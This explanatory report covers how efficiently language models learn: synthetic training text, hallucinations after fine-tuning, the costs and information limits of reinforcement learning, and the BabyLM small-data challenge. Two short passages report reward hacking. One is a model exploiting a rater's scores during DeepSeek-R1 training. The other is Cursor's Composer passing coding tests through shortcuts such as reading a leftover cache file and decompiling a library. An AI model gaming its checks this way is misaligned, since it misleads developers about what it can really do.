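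In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) pretrained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names in their normal order. This helped the models answer reversed questions but doubled the number of training tokens.

### What EntiGraph adds to the articles

A text about two items can mention either one first, so EntiGraph's output probably teaches many facts in both directions. Yang and colleagues did not test this separately. They attribute the gains instead to EntiGraph supplying relations that the original articles leave out. If one paragraph links A to B and another links B to C, a model trained on both may never learn how A relates to C. EntiGraph prompts for text about A and C together.

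They describe this with a formula for the share of all possible relations that a model knows after training on t synthetic texts:

known share ≈ p + C × (1 − average of (1 − a)^t)

Here p is the share of relations that the articles state outright, C is the share that can be worked out by following a chain of stated relations, and a is the chance that a new text will state a given relation of this second kind, over all of which the average is taken. Relations on many chains have a high a, so the model learns them early, and progress slows as only the rarer ones remain.

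One of their simulations has 100 items, and each possible relation between them has a 3% chance of appearing in the source. The source states about 300 of the 9,900 relations, but by their formula about 88% of the 9,900 follow from chains of stated relations. Under these assumptions, a collection implies about 30 times as many relations as it states, and rephrasing it would not add any of the implied ones.

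### New facts and wrong answers

Teaching a model new facts can also make it worse at questions it could already answer. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on a version of Google's PaLM 2. They asked the base model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, sampled many answers, and counted the fact as unknown if none were right. By this test, 36% of the facts in their collection were unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other facts.

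The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point the unknown examples had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned everything in the training set, and its test accuracy had fallen. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern in a formula:

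test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. A model that has learned a dataset of only known facts should score about 44%, and one that has learned a dataset of only unknown facts should score about 29%. The measured score for a dataset of only unknown facts was 25.8%.

The effect was largest on the facts that the base model had always got right. A model fine-tuned on only unknown facts still answered 95.6% of these known facts correctly after the best number of passes over the dataset, but 55.8% after 50 passes.

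*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two later explanations for these hallucinations. One is that the model treats any unfamiliar question like the unfamiliar examples in its training data, so it gives the same kind of answer as in those examples, whether or not it knows the correct one. The other is that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

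Gekhman and colleagues used single question-and-answer pairs, which the biography experiments suggest models store badly. More varied material seems to do less damage. Yang and colleagues asked their models to summarise the articles from memory. When asked for longer summaries, the model trained on the plain articles added many false claims and few important true ones. The EntiGraph model added more true claims and only a few false ones, at a rate similar to GPT-4's.

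### Models that write their own study material

GPT-4 wrote the EntiGraph texts, so Llama might have picked up some of GPT-4's own knowledge along with the articles. A 2026 thesis, *Continually self-improving AI*, repeats the experiment but uses Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model the same size as the student, to write the texts. The student's score was lower throughout than with GPT-4's texts, but it rose at the same rate as the amount of text increased. After 334 million tokens, it was higher than GPT-4's score without the articles.

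The thesis also reports an error check on a sample of 150 sentences from the GPT-4 texts. About half were opinions or interpretations, and the articles supported 94% of the rest. On a second collection, 15 lecture transcripts totaling 124,000 tokens, EntiGraph raised accuracy on course exams from 48.3% to 53.9%.

A related method in the thesis trains a model to write one document from a related one, such as a code tutorial from a research paper, then adds the generated documents to the pretraining collection. It needs no outside model. With equal computation, the method closed up to 60% of the gap in prediction quality between training on a fixed collection and training on unlimited new text.

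*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) gave models the same invented facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and in some cases the models generalised better from the prompt. The researchers then had a model draw inferences from facts in its prompt and added these to the fine-tuning data, which improved generalisation on several kinds of test. This should help with reversal in particular, because a model given "A is B" in its prompt can easily write "B is A".

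Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) go further in *Self-Adapting Language Models* by training a model to write its own fine-tuning examples from a new text. The model can also set details of the training, such as the learning rate. It is then fine-tuned on the examples and tested, and the test score is the reward for reinforcement learning that improves its choices. The method takes a lot of compute because each attempt needs its own round of fine-tuning before it can be scored. Zweiger and colleagues describe it as a promising step towards models that can adapt themselves.

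### Putting the document in the prompt

The simplest alternative is to put the document in the prompt. The model can use the facts immediately, and Berglund and colleagues found that it can also reverse them, inferring "B is A" from "A is B". In Yang and colleagues' experiment, giving Llama retrieved passages worked better than training it on 455 million synthetic tokens. Some models accept prompts of a million tokens or more, enough for several books or a full grammar of a language that barely appears in the model's training data.

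But the model keeps nothing once the conversation ends, so someone has to supply the document again, and processing it again uses energy each time. A server can save some of that energy by storing a processed prompt and reusing it when many questions share the same text. Someone also has to know which document is needed. That was easy in Yang and colleagues' test, because every question named the article and its author, and the search program found the right article 99.6% of the time.

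A trained model can use what it has learned even when a question doesn't mention the source. After further training on instructions, the EntiGraph model answered a general question about how American dentistry had changed by drawing on one of the articles, which the question did not mention. Training and retrieval also worked better together than either alone.

### Tokens and computation per fact

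The table compares these routes for a model with 8 billion parameters, assuming each fact is one sentence of 12 tokens, the average in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, and reading a prompt takes two. The energy figures assume that training uses 0.2 joules per token, a quarter of the figure for Olmo 3 32B, and that reading uses a third as much as training.

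| Route | Tokens | Operations | Joules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on one question and answer, 50 passes | 600 | 3 × 10^13 | 120 |
| Training on 1,000 varied statements of the fact | 12,000 | 6 × 10^14 | 2,400 |
| EntiGraph, training only | 38,000 | 2 × 10^15 | 7,600 |
| Reading retrieved passages, each question | 2,000 | 3 × 10^13 | 130 |
| Reading the whole article, each question | 5,000 | 8 × 10^13 | 330 |

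The method in the first row takes the least training, but the model may be able to answer only the question it was trained on. The 50 passes come from Gekhman and colleagues and are close to the 48 exposures that Tan and colleagues' adapter needed to store most of a made-up identifier. The 1,000 statements are a round number from Allen-Zhu and Li's later work, and Yang and colleagues estimate that hundreds to thousands are needed.

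With EntiGraph, a model trains twice on 350 synthetic tokens for each original token, or 8,400 tokens for a 12-token sentence. Llama learned the answers to only about 22% of the questions during training, so it needed about 38,000 tokens per fact learned. This estimate is rough because many of the questions ask about a text's themes and tone.

The EntiGraph run used about eight times as much energy as estimated in the table because its GPUs processed tokens much more slowly than Olmo's did. It ran for 41 hours on eight H100 GPUs, which is about 330 GPU-hours and 400 kilowatt-hours.

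The table also leaves out the energy used to generate the synthetic text. If generating a token takes twenty times as much GPU time as training on one, as it did for Olmo, generating the text would take ten times as much energy as training on it, even if a model as small as Llama 3 8B generated it.

Reading a 5,000-token article takes so little computation that EntiGraph's training would break even only after about 550,000 questions, or some 2,000 per article. Including the computation for writing the synthetic training text raises this to about 6 million questions. If the model instead had to read the entire collection to answer each question, training would break even after about 2,100 questions, or about 23,000 with the writing included.

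## Reinforcement learning: few tasks, heavy computation

A model has to learn new facts from text, but it can get better at mathematics or programming by practising, as long as a program can check its answers. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies the problems and the checker, and the model writes its own attempts. Even when there are few problems, the model makes millions of attempts, and generating them takes most of the processor time.

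The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning traces served as training data in several of the small fine-tuning studies. DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and published the running costs later that year in the supplement to the journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The company first trained a model called R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, using reinforcement learning without any supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

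### The training loop

Each round began with 512 questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each, for a total of 8,192 episodes, and each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long.

A checker then scored every episode. For a mathematics problem, it compared the final answer with the known one and gave 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. For a programming problem, it ran the code on test cases. A second score with equal weight rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and its answer between the required markers, but neither score depended on the content of the reasoning.

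Next, the program compared the 16 answers to the same question and gave each one an "advantage":

advantage = (score − average of the 16 scores) / standard deviation of the 16 scores

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and all 16 have the correct layout, so only the score for correctness matters. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 answers are right or all 16 are wrong, every answer scores the same as the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

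Finally, the program adjusted the parameters to make each token more probable in above-average answers and less probable in below-average ones, in proportion to the advantage. It stopped adjusting an answer's probability once that had moved too far from its old value, and it applied a penalty when the model differed from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. The program split the 8,192 episodes into 16 batches of 512, took one training step on each batch, and started the next round with the updated model.

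R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, or 650 rounds and 5.3 million episodes. The number of different questions is less certain. Each step used the number of episodes generated from 32 questions, so the run drew 332,800 questions, counting repeats. The paper describes this as 1.6 passes over the data, which implies 208,000 different questions. But the supplement lists only 80,000 (26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic), and the run would have gone through those about four times.

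During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its accuracy on the hardest of five levels in a large set of competition problems rose from about 55% to 90%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Both the AIME score and the answer length jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the limit on answer length.

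### What the run cost

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, for about 198 hours. It then built R1 from the same base model, using several thousand example conversations, a second run of reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 examples, and a final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, but its answers were easier to read and no longer mixed Chinese with English.

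The supplement prices a GPU-hour at $2. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of the base model at about $6 million, which the table converts to GPU-hours at the same price. The energy column uses the same factor as for Olmo, 1.2 kilowatt-hours per GPU-hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost | Megawatt-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 3 million | about $6 million | about 3,600 |
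| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 | 121 |
| Generating the supervised examples | 5,000 | $10,000 | 6 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 | 49 |
| All post-training | 147,000 | $294,000 | 176 |

Post-training therefore cost about a twentieth as much as the base model. The table leaves out DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller model. When R1 came out, some critics suspected the company of understating its training costs, but Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* found this implausible.

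Reinforcement learning differs from pretraining far more in data than in computation. Based on the average lengths in the supplement, the mathematics, science and logic questions total about 13 million tokens, roughly a millionth of the pretraining text. Training R1-Zero alone used about a thirtieth of the base model's GPU-hours, and each episode took about 68 seconds on one GPU.

### Two million attempts at one problem

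In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a single problem. They tested it on MATH500 and five other sets of mathematics problems.

| Problems in the training set | MATH500 (%) | Average of six tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
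| 1 | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| 2 | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| 1,209 | 73.6 | 35.9 |

The single problem in the table is a geometry question, but many others worked nearly as well. One asks how fast the wind must blow to put a certain pressure on a sail. The last step is to find the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, but the dataset gives the answer as 12.8. Before any training, the model wrote 12.7 in 58% of its attempts and 12.8 in 6%.

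To train on one problem, Wang and colleagues filled each batch with 128 copies of it and had the model answer each copy eight times, so every step used 1,024 attempts. With the sail problem, the MATH500 score peaked at 74.0% after 1,860 steps, or 1.9 million attempts. With the geometry problem, it peaked after 2 million attempts. The run on 1,209 problems peaked after 1,160 steps, or about 1.2 million attempts, so training on a single problem saved no computation.

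Even at 500 tokens an attempt, the model wrote about a billion tokens on the sail problem, whereas supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 reasoning traces used about 10 million.

All that text contained very little information from outside the model, because the checker's verdicts follow from the correct answer and the model's own attempts. Suppose Alice wants Bob to reproduce the trained model, and he already has the base model, the question and her training procedure. She only has to send him the answer, because he can then recompute the 1.9 million attempts and their verdicts himself. The base model gave the correct answer, 12.8, in 6.3% of its attempts, so sending it takes log2(1/0.063), or about 4 bits.

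The scores also soon carried almost no information, because the model was solving the training problem almost every time before step 100, or about 100,000 attempts. Its average across the six tests still rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this later gain to the entropy loss, a term in the loss function that rewards varied output. On MATH500, the model reached 63.4% with the entropy loss alone, 71.8% with the scores alone, and about 75% with both.

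A gain of 27 points without any feedback suggests the model could already solve many of these problems and was failing for other reasons. On one test problem, the untrained model repeated a single word and never gave an answer. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to correcting such faults, both with the full training set and with some of the single problems, though training on the sail problem brought a clear gain beyond that. Training on one number theory problem brought the model to 64.0% after only 20 steps.

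Other models gained less. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which had already been through post-training, rose from an average of 17.5% to 19.0% when trained on one problem and to 19.8% when trained on 1,209, so the number of problems made little difference for this model either.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a problem written to combine several subjects did better than any existing one. Wang and colleagues similarly found that training on their geometry problem raised accuracy on an easy set of school science questions from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on all 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%.

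### At most one bit per episode

Thinking Machines Lab uses the number of episodes to calculate an upper limit on how much a model can learn from reinforcement learning. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, so these scores carry at most 5.3 million bits over R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes. The score for correct layout could add up to another bit per episode, but only until the model had learned the layout.

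An episode carries a full bit only if the model is as likely to pass as to fail. If it passes with probability p, the score carries on average

H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

bits. Dwarkesh Patel, in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, compares this with supervised learning, where the model sees the right answer and gains −log2(p) bits from it.

| Chance of the right answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from a pass or fail |
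|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Patel adds that pretraining takes about the same computation for each tenfold rise in the chance of a right answer. A model that starts from random weights would therefore spend nearly all of its training in the top rows, where a score carries almost no information. This explains why developers use reinforcement learning only after pretraining. DeepSeek-V3-Base got 15.6% on AIME, and at that rate a score carries 0.62 bits. According to the supplement, the base model can write plausible solutions because its pretraining text included mathematics and code, and reinforcement learning can then pick the good ones.

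DeepSeek added no synthetic data to the pretraining text, but it found that some of the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Its base model may therefore have learned from those models indirectly before R1-Zero's training began.

### Ord's comparison with pretraining

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, compared the information in pretraining and reinforcement learning in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). With a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, identifying the next token takes about 16 bits. This falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is. For most of pretraining, the context makes the next token fairly predictable, so each token offers about 3 bits.

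A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives one score, so it gets less than 0.0001 bits of information per token. For the longest tasks, such as an hour or more of software work, Ord guesses that each episode takes a million tokens. He estimates that reinforcement learning gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information to learn from per hour of training than pretraining does.

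Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits and that a model may learn much less than the data offers in either kind of training. He adds that scores with partial credit could carry more than one bit, and that some bits are more useful than others. Whether a model succeeded at a task nearly always matters to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment hardly matters.

The first of these caveats matters most for the figure of 3 bits per token. Most of those bits are noise, because no amount of training would let a model predict exactly which word a writer picked. A model absorbs only about one bit from every 38 tokens, according to the estimate of excess description length for pretraining, which excludes that noise. On that estimate, a 10,000-token episode would replace about 260 bits of pretraining, compared with 30,000 by Ord's figure.

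Ord supports his figure by comparing GPT-4's size with its training text. He assumes the model has about 10^12 parameters, holding 3 × 10^13 bits, and was trained on 10^13 tokens, so it could store 3 bits per token. At the 3.95 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues measured, it could store only 0.4 bits per token.

Generating tokens also takes far longer than reading them, which widens the gap further. Energy figures for Olmo 3 32B reflect both effects. Its reinforcement learning used 168 megawatt-hours for 2.36 million episodes, or about 256,000 joules per episode, and each episode provided at most one bit of information. Pretraining used about 20 joules per bit absorbed. Reinforcement learning therefore used about 13,000 times as much energy per bit, which is within Ord's range. The pretraining figure is only a rough estimate, and the reinforcement learning figure assumes that the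 model learned the full bit from every episode.

Ord expects the shortage of information in reinforcement learning to make its gains less broad. Pretraining on the whole internet improved models at thousands of things nobody had aimed for, but he thinks reinforcement learning will produce deep ability in the chosen tasks and fewer unexpected gains elsewhere. The science gains from training on a single mathematics problem are only weak evidence against this, because school science questions are close to school mathematics and part of the gain came from better formatting.

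In a later essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, Ord argues that reinforcement learning also scales poorly. In a chart OpenAI published for its o1 model, using 100 times as much computation on each answer raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much in training raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times as much computation.

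Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) replies that the chart has few points and no numbers on its horizontal axis, and that a better training algorithm has more than doubled the slope in smaller experiments. The low information content of each episode also does not explain a shallow slope, because if every bit took 10,000 times as much computation, the curve would shift sideways and keep its shape.

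### Adapters of rank 1

If reinforcement learning supplies so few bits, a small adapter should be able to store them all. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 competition problems, with 32 attempts at each. The lab chose Llama over the Qwen models because Qwen's pretraining data improves its mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds.

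The run had 320,000 episodes, which provided at most 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 LoRA adapter for this model has 3 million parameters and could hold about 6 million bits, at 2 bits per parameter. With the best learning rate found in each case, the rank-1 adapter matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning on both the competition problems and a set of primary-school problems.

Thinking Machines Lab then repeated the test with Qwen3 8B on a larger and harder set of problems, allowing answers of up to 8,192 tokens. The model improved at almost the same pace with adapters of different ranks as with full fine-tuning, and in every case it learned to check its work and go back over mistakes. The lab predicts that an adapter could also reproduce R1-Zero.

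The experiments show that the adapter had enough capacity for what the model learned, but not how many bits the model used. Extra capacity can even do harm. *Structure Over Scale* reports that, at moderate batch sizes, raising an adapter's rank past a threshold during reinforcement learning could make performance collapse permanently. Thinking Machines Lab did not see this collapse, perhaps because it tuned the learning rate separately for each rank.

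### More bits per episode, and more useful ones

The easiest way to get more information from an episode is to use a finer score. If a program is run on ten tests and the score is the number it passes, there are 11 possible scores, so the score can carry up to log2(11), or about 3.5 bits. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from any single score, even one recorded with 32 bits of precision.

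Finer scores often come from another model, but the model in training can learn to exploit them. While training R1, DeepSeek used one model to rate how helpful another's answers were. The ratings kept rising while performance on programming contests fell, because the model in training had learned to exploit the rater's scoring. DeepSeek therefore scored reasoning tasks only with fixed rules and used model-based ratings only in the last 400 steps.

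Another approach gives feedback on each token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes a student model that writes its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, and a stronger teacher model that supplies a probability for every token. A 10,000-token attempt yields 10,000 small corrections, whereas reinforcement learning would yield one score. McKay's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that a student reached 70% on the 2024 AIME with 1,800 GPU-hours of this training, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. The saving in computation depends on having a teacher that already has the skill.

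Cursor, which makes the AI programming tool of the same name, trains its model without a stronger teacher. *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that a coding session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the final score gives little clue to which step went wrong. If the model tries to use a tool that does not exist, recovers, and finishes the job, the mistake hardly affects the score. Cursor inserts a short hint just before the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model, for that step only, to give the changed probabilities without the hint.

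*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) defends the plain pass-or-fail score. Its author had accepted Ord's argument but could not reconcile it with the speed of reinforcement learning, which can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps. The essay proposes that the few bits the score provides all concern the task. Pretraining supplies far more bits, but most of them help predict words that don't affect whether an answer is right.

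The essay's evidence is a comparison between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning a model to reproduce its own successful attempts token by token. If only the number of bits mattered, this imitation should work better, but in practice it works less well than reinforcement learning on the same kind of attempts. The author calls the whole account speculative and gives no measurements. The account is consistent with the gains from training a handful of parameters, since a small but well-aimed change to a base model can have a large effect.

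According to the same essay, a shortage of bits does limit reinforcement learning. It can turn a base model into a good one if the two are already close, but it could not teach a language from nothing. Developers therefore add a stage such as Olmo's midtraining, which raises the pass rate before reinforcement learning starts.

Reinforcement learning can still produce new abilities despite this limit. Patel's example is AlphaGo, the Go program that found a move no human expert would have played. It trained against copies of itself, so it won about half its games, and each result gave it as much information as a win or a loss can provide. Patel notes that the training also took an unusual amount of computation for its time.

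### When post-training outgrows pretraining

R1's post-training cost a twentieth as much as its base model, and Epoch AI describes reinforcement learning as a small fraction of the total at the time of OpenAI's o1 and o3. In early 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* announced a model trained from the same pretrained model as its predecessor, with 20 times as much reinforcement learning. According to Cursor, post-training used more computation than pretraining the base model.

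Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026. It started from Kimi K2.5, an openly released model from the Chinese company Moonshot with about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active per token. Creeta, in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, reads Cursor's launch graphic as showing that about 85% of the model's training computation was Cursor's own, nearly six times what Moonshot had used. But according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor first continued the pretraining on a large collection of code, so the 85% includes that pretraining as well as reinforcement learning.

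| Model | Post-training compared with the base model | Measured in |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | about 5% | cost |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B (2025) | about 15% | GPU-hours |
| Composer 1.5 (2026) | over 100% | computation |
| Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | about 570%, including further pretraining | computation |

These are all the figures the companies have made public, and two of the four models come from a company that did not pretrain its own base model. Such a company has a strong reason to put its computing budget into post-training, so Composer may not be typical of models from the large laboratories.

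The number of tasks needed grows with the computation. As Composer 2.5 improved, it began to solve most of its training problems, and problems that a model always solves don't help train it. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, and selected and created harder ones during the run. In one kind of task, a program removes a feature from a working codebase, and the model has to rewrite the feature so that the tests pass.

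The model sometimes took shortcuts. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled a library to reconstruct the missing code. A pass obtained this way still counts as one bit of feedback, but it teaches the model about the test setup and little about programming.

Cursor hasn't published its GPU-hours, so its electricity use can't be calculated directly. If Kimi K2.5 took as much computation to pretrain as DeepSeek's base model, which activates a similar number of parameters per token, Cursor's share would be roughly 17 million GPU-hours, or 20 gigawatt-hours, more than a hundred times what DeepSeek's post-training used. The true figure could be higher, because generating tokens uses GPUs less efficiently than pretraining. Cursor is training its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much computation in total.

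## Training a language model on as many words as a child hears

A base model that learns to reason from 29 examples, or from a single geometry problem, has already been trained on trillions of words. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that. To find out how much of this difference is due to how children and models learn, researchers have trained models from random weights on about as many words as a child hears.

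### Estimates of a child's exposure

The most widely used estimate of how many words a child hears comes from Gilkerson and colleagues (2017), who analysed all-day recordings of young children's surroundings with software that counts adult words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses it to derive a range of 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. The count includes speech that the child only overhears. Speech addressed to the child varies by a factor of 10 or more between cultures and social groups. The recordings covered children up to about age four, so the total for age 12 assumes that older children hear words at the same rate. It also leaves out what they read.

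Other estimates are higher. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites about 50 million words by age five, or 10 million a year, which is above the top of Gilkerson's range. Dwarkesh Patel assumes 2,000 words an hour, heard or read, to get 200 million by adulthood. That takes 100,000 hours, or about 15 hours a day for 18 years, so he is assuming that people hear or read words at that rate for all their waking hours.

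The table compares these figures with those for Qwen 3, which Alibaba pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 27 trillion words at three words for every four tokens.

| Estimate | Words | Qwen 3's pretraining text is larger by |
|---|---|---|
| By age 12, lowest rate | 24 million | 1,100,000 times |
| By age 12, highest rate | 84 million | 320,000 times |
| By age 5, as cited by Bazin and colleagues | 50 million | 540,000 times |
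| By adulthood, Patel | 200 million | 135,000 times |

Patel's figures are 200 million tokens for a person and tens to hundreds of trillions for a frontier model, a gap of about 50,000-fold to a million-fold. He describes the gap as close to a million-fold, which is the top of that range.

### The BabyLM challenge

Warstadt and colleagues launched the BabyLM challenge in 2023 to see how well a language model can learn from about as many words as a child hears. Entrants in the "Strict" track may train on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by adolescence. The limit in the "Strict-Small" track is 10 million words, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years. About 56% of the text the organisers supplied in the first round was transcribed or scripted speech. Film subtitles made up 31% of the text, and speech addressed to children only 5%, because researchers have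 transcribed fewer than 10 million words of such speech.

The main test is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 0.5. One person scores about 0.9, and the combined judgement of several people scores 0.96.

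A second test, drawn from the GLUE collections, covers question answering and inference after fine-tuning. A third, MSGS, measures whether a model tends to follow grammatical or superficial rules. The model first learns to sort sentences whose labels fit one rule of each kind equally well, for example "contains an adjective" (grammatical) and "contains the word *the*" (superficial). It then sorts new sentences for which the two rules give different labels. A score of 1 means the model always followed the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always followed the superficial one.

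| Model | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE | MSGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, organisers' baseline | 10 million words | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | 10 million words | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| OPT-125M, organisers' baseline | 100 million words | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.26 |

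ELC-BERT beat a model that had processed about 15,000 times as much text on two of the three tests. It changes how the layers connect, so that each layer receives its own mixture of the outputs of all the layers before it. ELC-BERT did better with 10 million words than the baseline did with 100 million, so on these scores the better design made more difference than a tenfold increase in data.

The comparison with Llama 2 favors the small model, though. Llama did the GLUE tasks from examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning. ELC-BERT also fills in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap, and models of this kind do better on BLiMP than models that read from left to right. The best left-to-right model that Bazin and colleagues list at 100 million words scored 0.75. Left-to-right models are the closer analogy to a child, who hears sentences in order and has to produce them too.

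The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, combined both kinds of training and scored 0.81 with 10 million words and 0.86 with 100 million. Only a third of its training text came from the organisers' collection. Another third came from Cosmopedia, a set of textbook-style passages written by a language model. The contest counts those words like any others, although the model that wrote them was trained on far more text than any child hears.

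Since 2025, entrants to the BabyLM Challenge may train a model on no more than ten times their track's word limit, counting repeats. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes winners that hid the words the model was worst at predicting, used a diffusion model, or had a larger model score the small one's stories. In the 100-million-word track, nobody beat the previous year's GPT-BERT, which the organisers had retrained under the new limit. Many teams ordered the text from simple to difficult, roughly as a child experiences language, but this rarely helped. Ordering the text by how difficult it was for the model worked better.

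### Grammar that ten times the text does not teach

To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. A learner who had heard only shorter sentences might conclude that the first "is" moves, which gives "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" Children get this right although they seldom hear sentences that would show which rule is correct, and linguists have argued for decades over whether this means that part of grammar is innate.

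Small language models mostly get these constructions wrong. A left-to-right model trained on 10 million words scored 0.65 on PoSH-Bench, a set of pairs built around them, and did little better than chance on questions. Training on 50 million words did not help. Bazin and colleagues also find, across the studies they reviewed, that most of what small models learn about grammar comes from the first 10 million words, and that the models still fail at 100 million words on the constructions they failed on at 10 million. They conclude that these models neither refute nor prove the case for innate grammar.

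Training on child-directed speech rather than other text makes little difference. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on an equal amount of Wikipedia text. If children depend on something in the way people talk to them, these models are not using it.

A model also trains on the same text repeatedly, while a child hears each sentence once. Ten passes over 100 million words come to a billion words of practice. The organisers defend some repetition on the grounds that people can learn from memories. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) say they capped it because hundreds of passes would be developmentally implausible and favour teams with more computers.

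The small models most clearly lack the ability to learn from a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues tried to replace the fine-tuning tests with examples in the prompt but gave up because models of this size could not use them. They cite earlier work showing that the internal mechanism for copying a pattern from the prompt appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 150 times the words a 12-year-old has heard. Children can pick up the rules of a game from one demonstration well before that age.

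### The 2026 round

The fourth round added a track in which models learn English, Dutch and Chinese from a combined 100 million words. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that, in early May 2026, the best score on the English BLiMP for a model trained on about 100 million words was 80.75%. For models trained on 50 million words, it reports best scores of 81.70% on a Dutch equivalent and 78.60% on a Chinese one.

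An AI system built the top entry in the 10-million-word track. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Qiushi Engine, an autonomous research program from Zhejiang University, read the literature, designed the experiments and trained the models. On 8 September its best model led the public leaderboard, averaging 42.25 over nine tests, against 41.80 for the best entry from anyone else. Among the ten leading entries that the Zhejiang team compare, BLiMP scores run from 67 to 73. Scores were higher in 2023 and 2024, when entrants could repeat the text without limit. In the first round, the organisers had also removed test sentences with rare words.

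The ten models score much worse on the tests of knowledge and reasoning. They can tell many good sentences from bad ones, but they understand very little of what the sentences describe. On everyday physical common sense they score 36 to 41, where guessing would give 37.5. On keeping track of objects as somebody moves them between boxes, they score 17 to 29, where guessing among the five candidate answers in the 2025 version would give 20.

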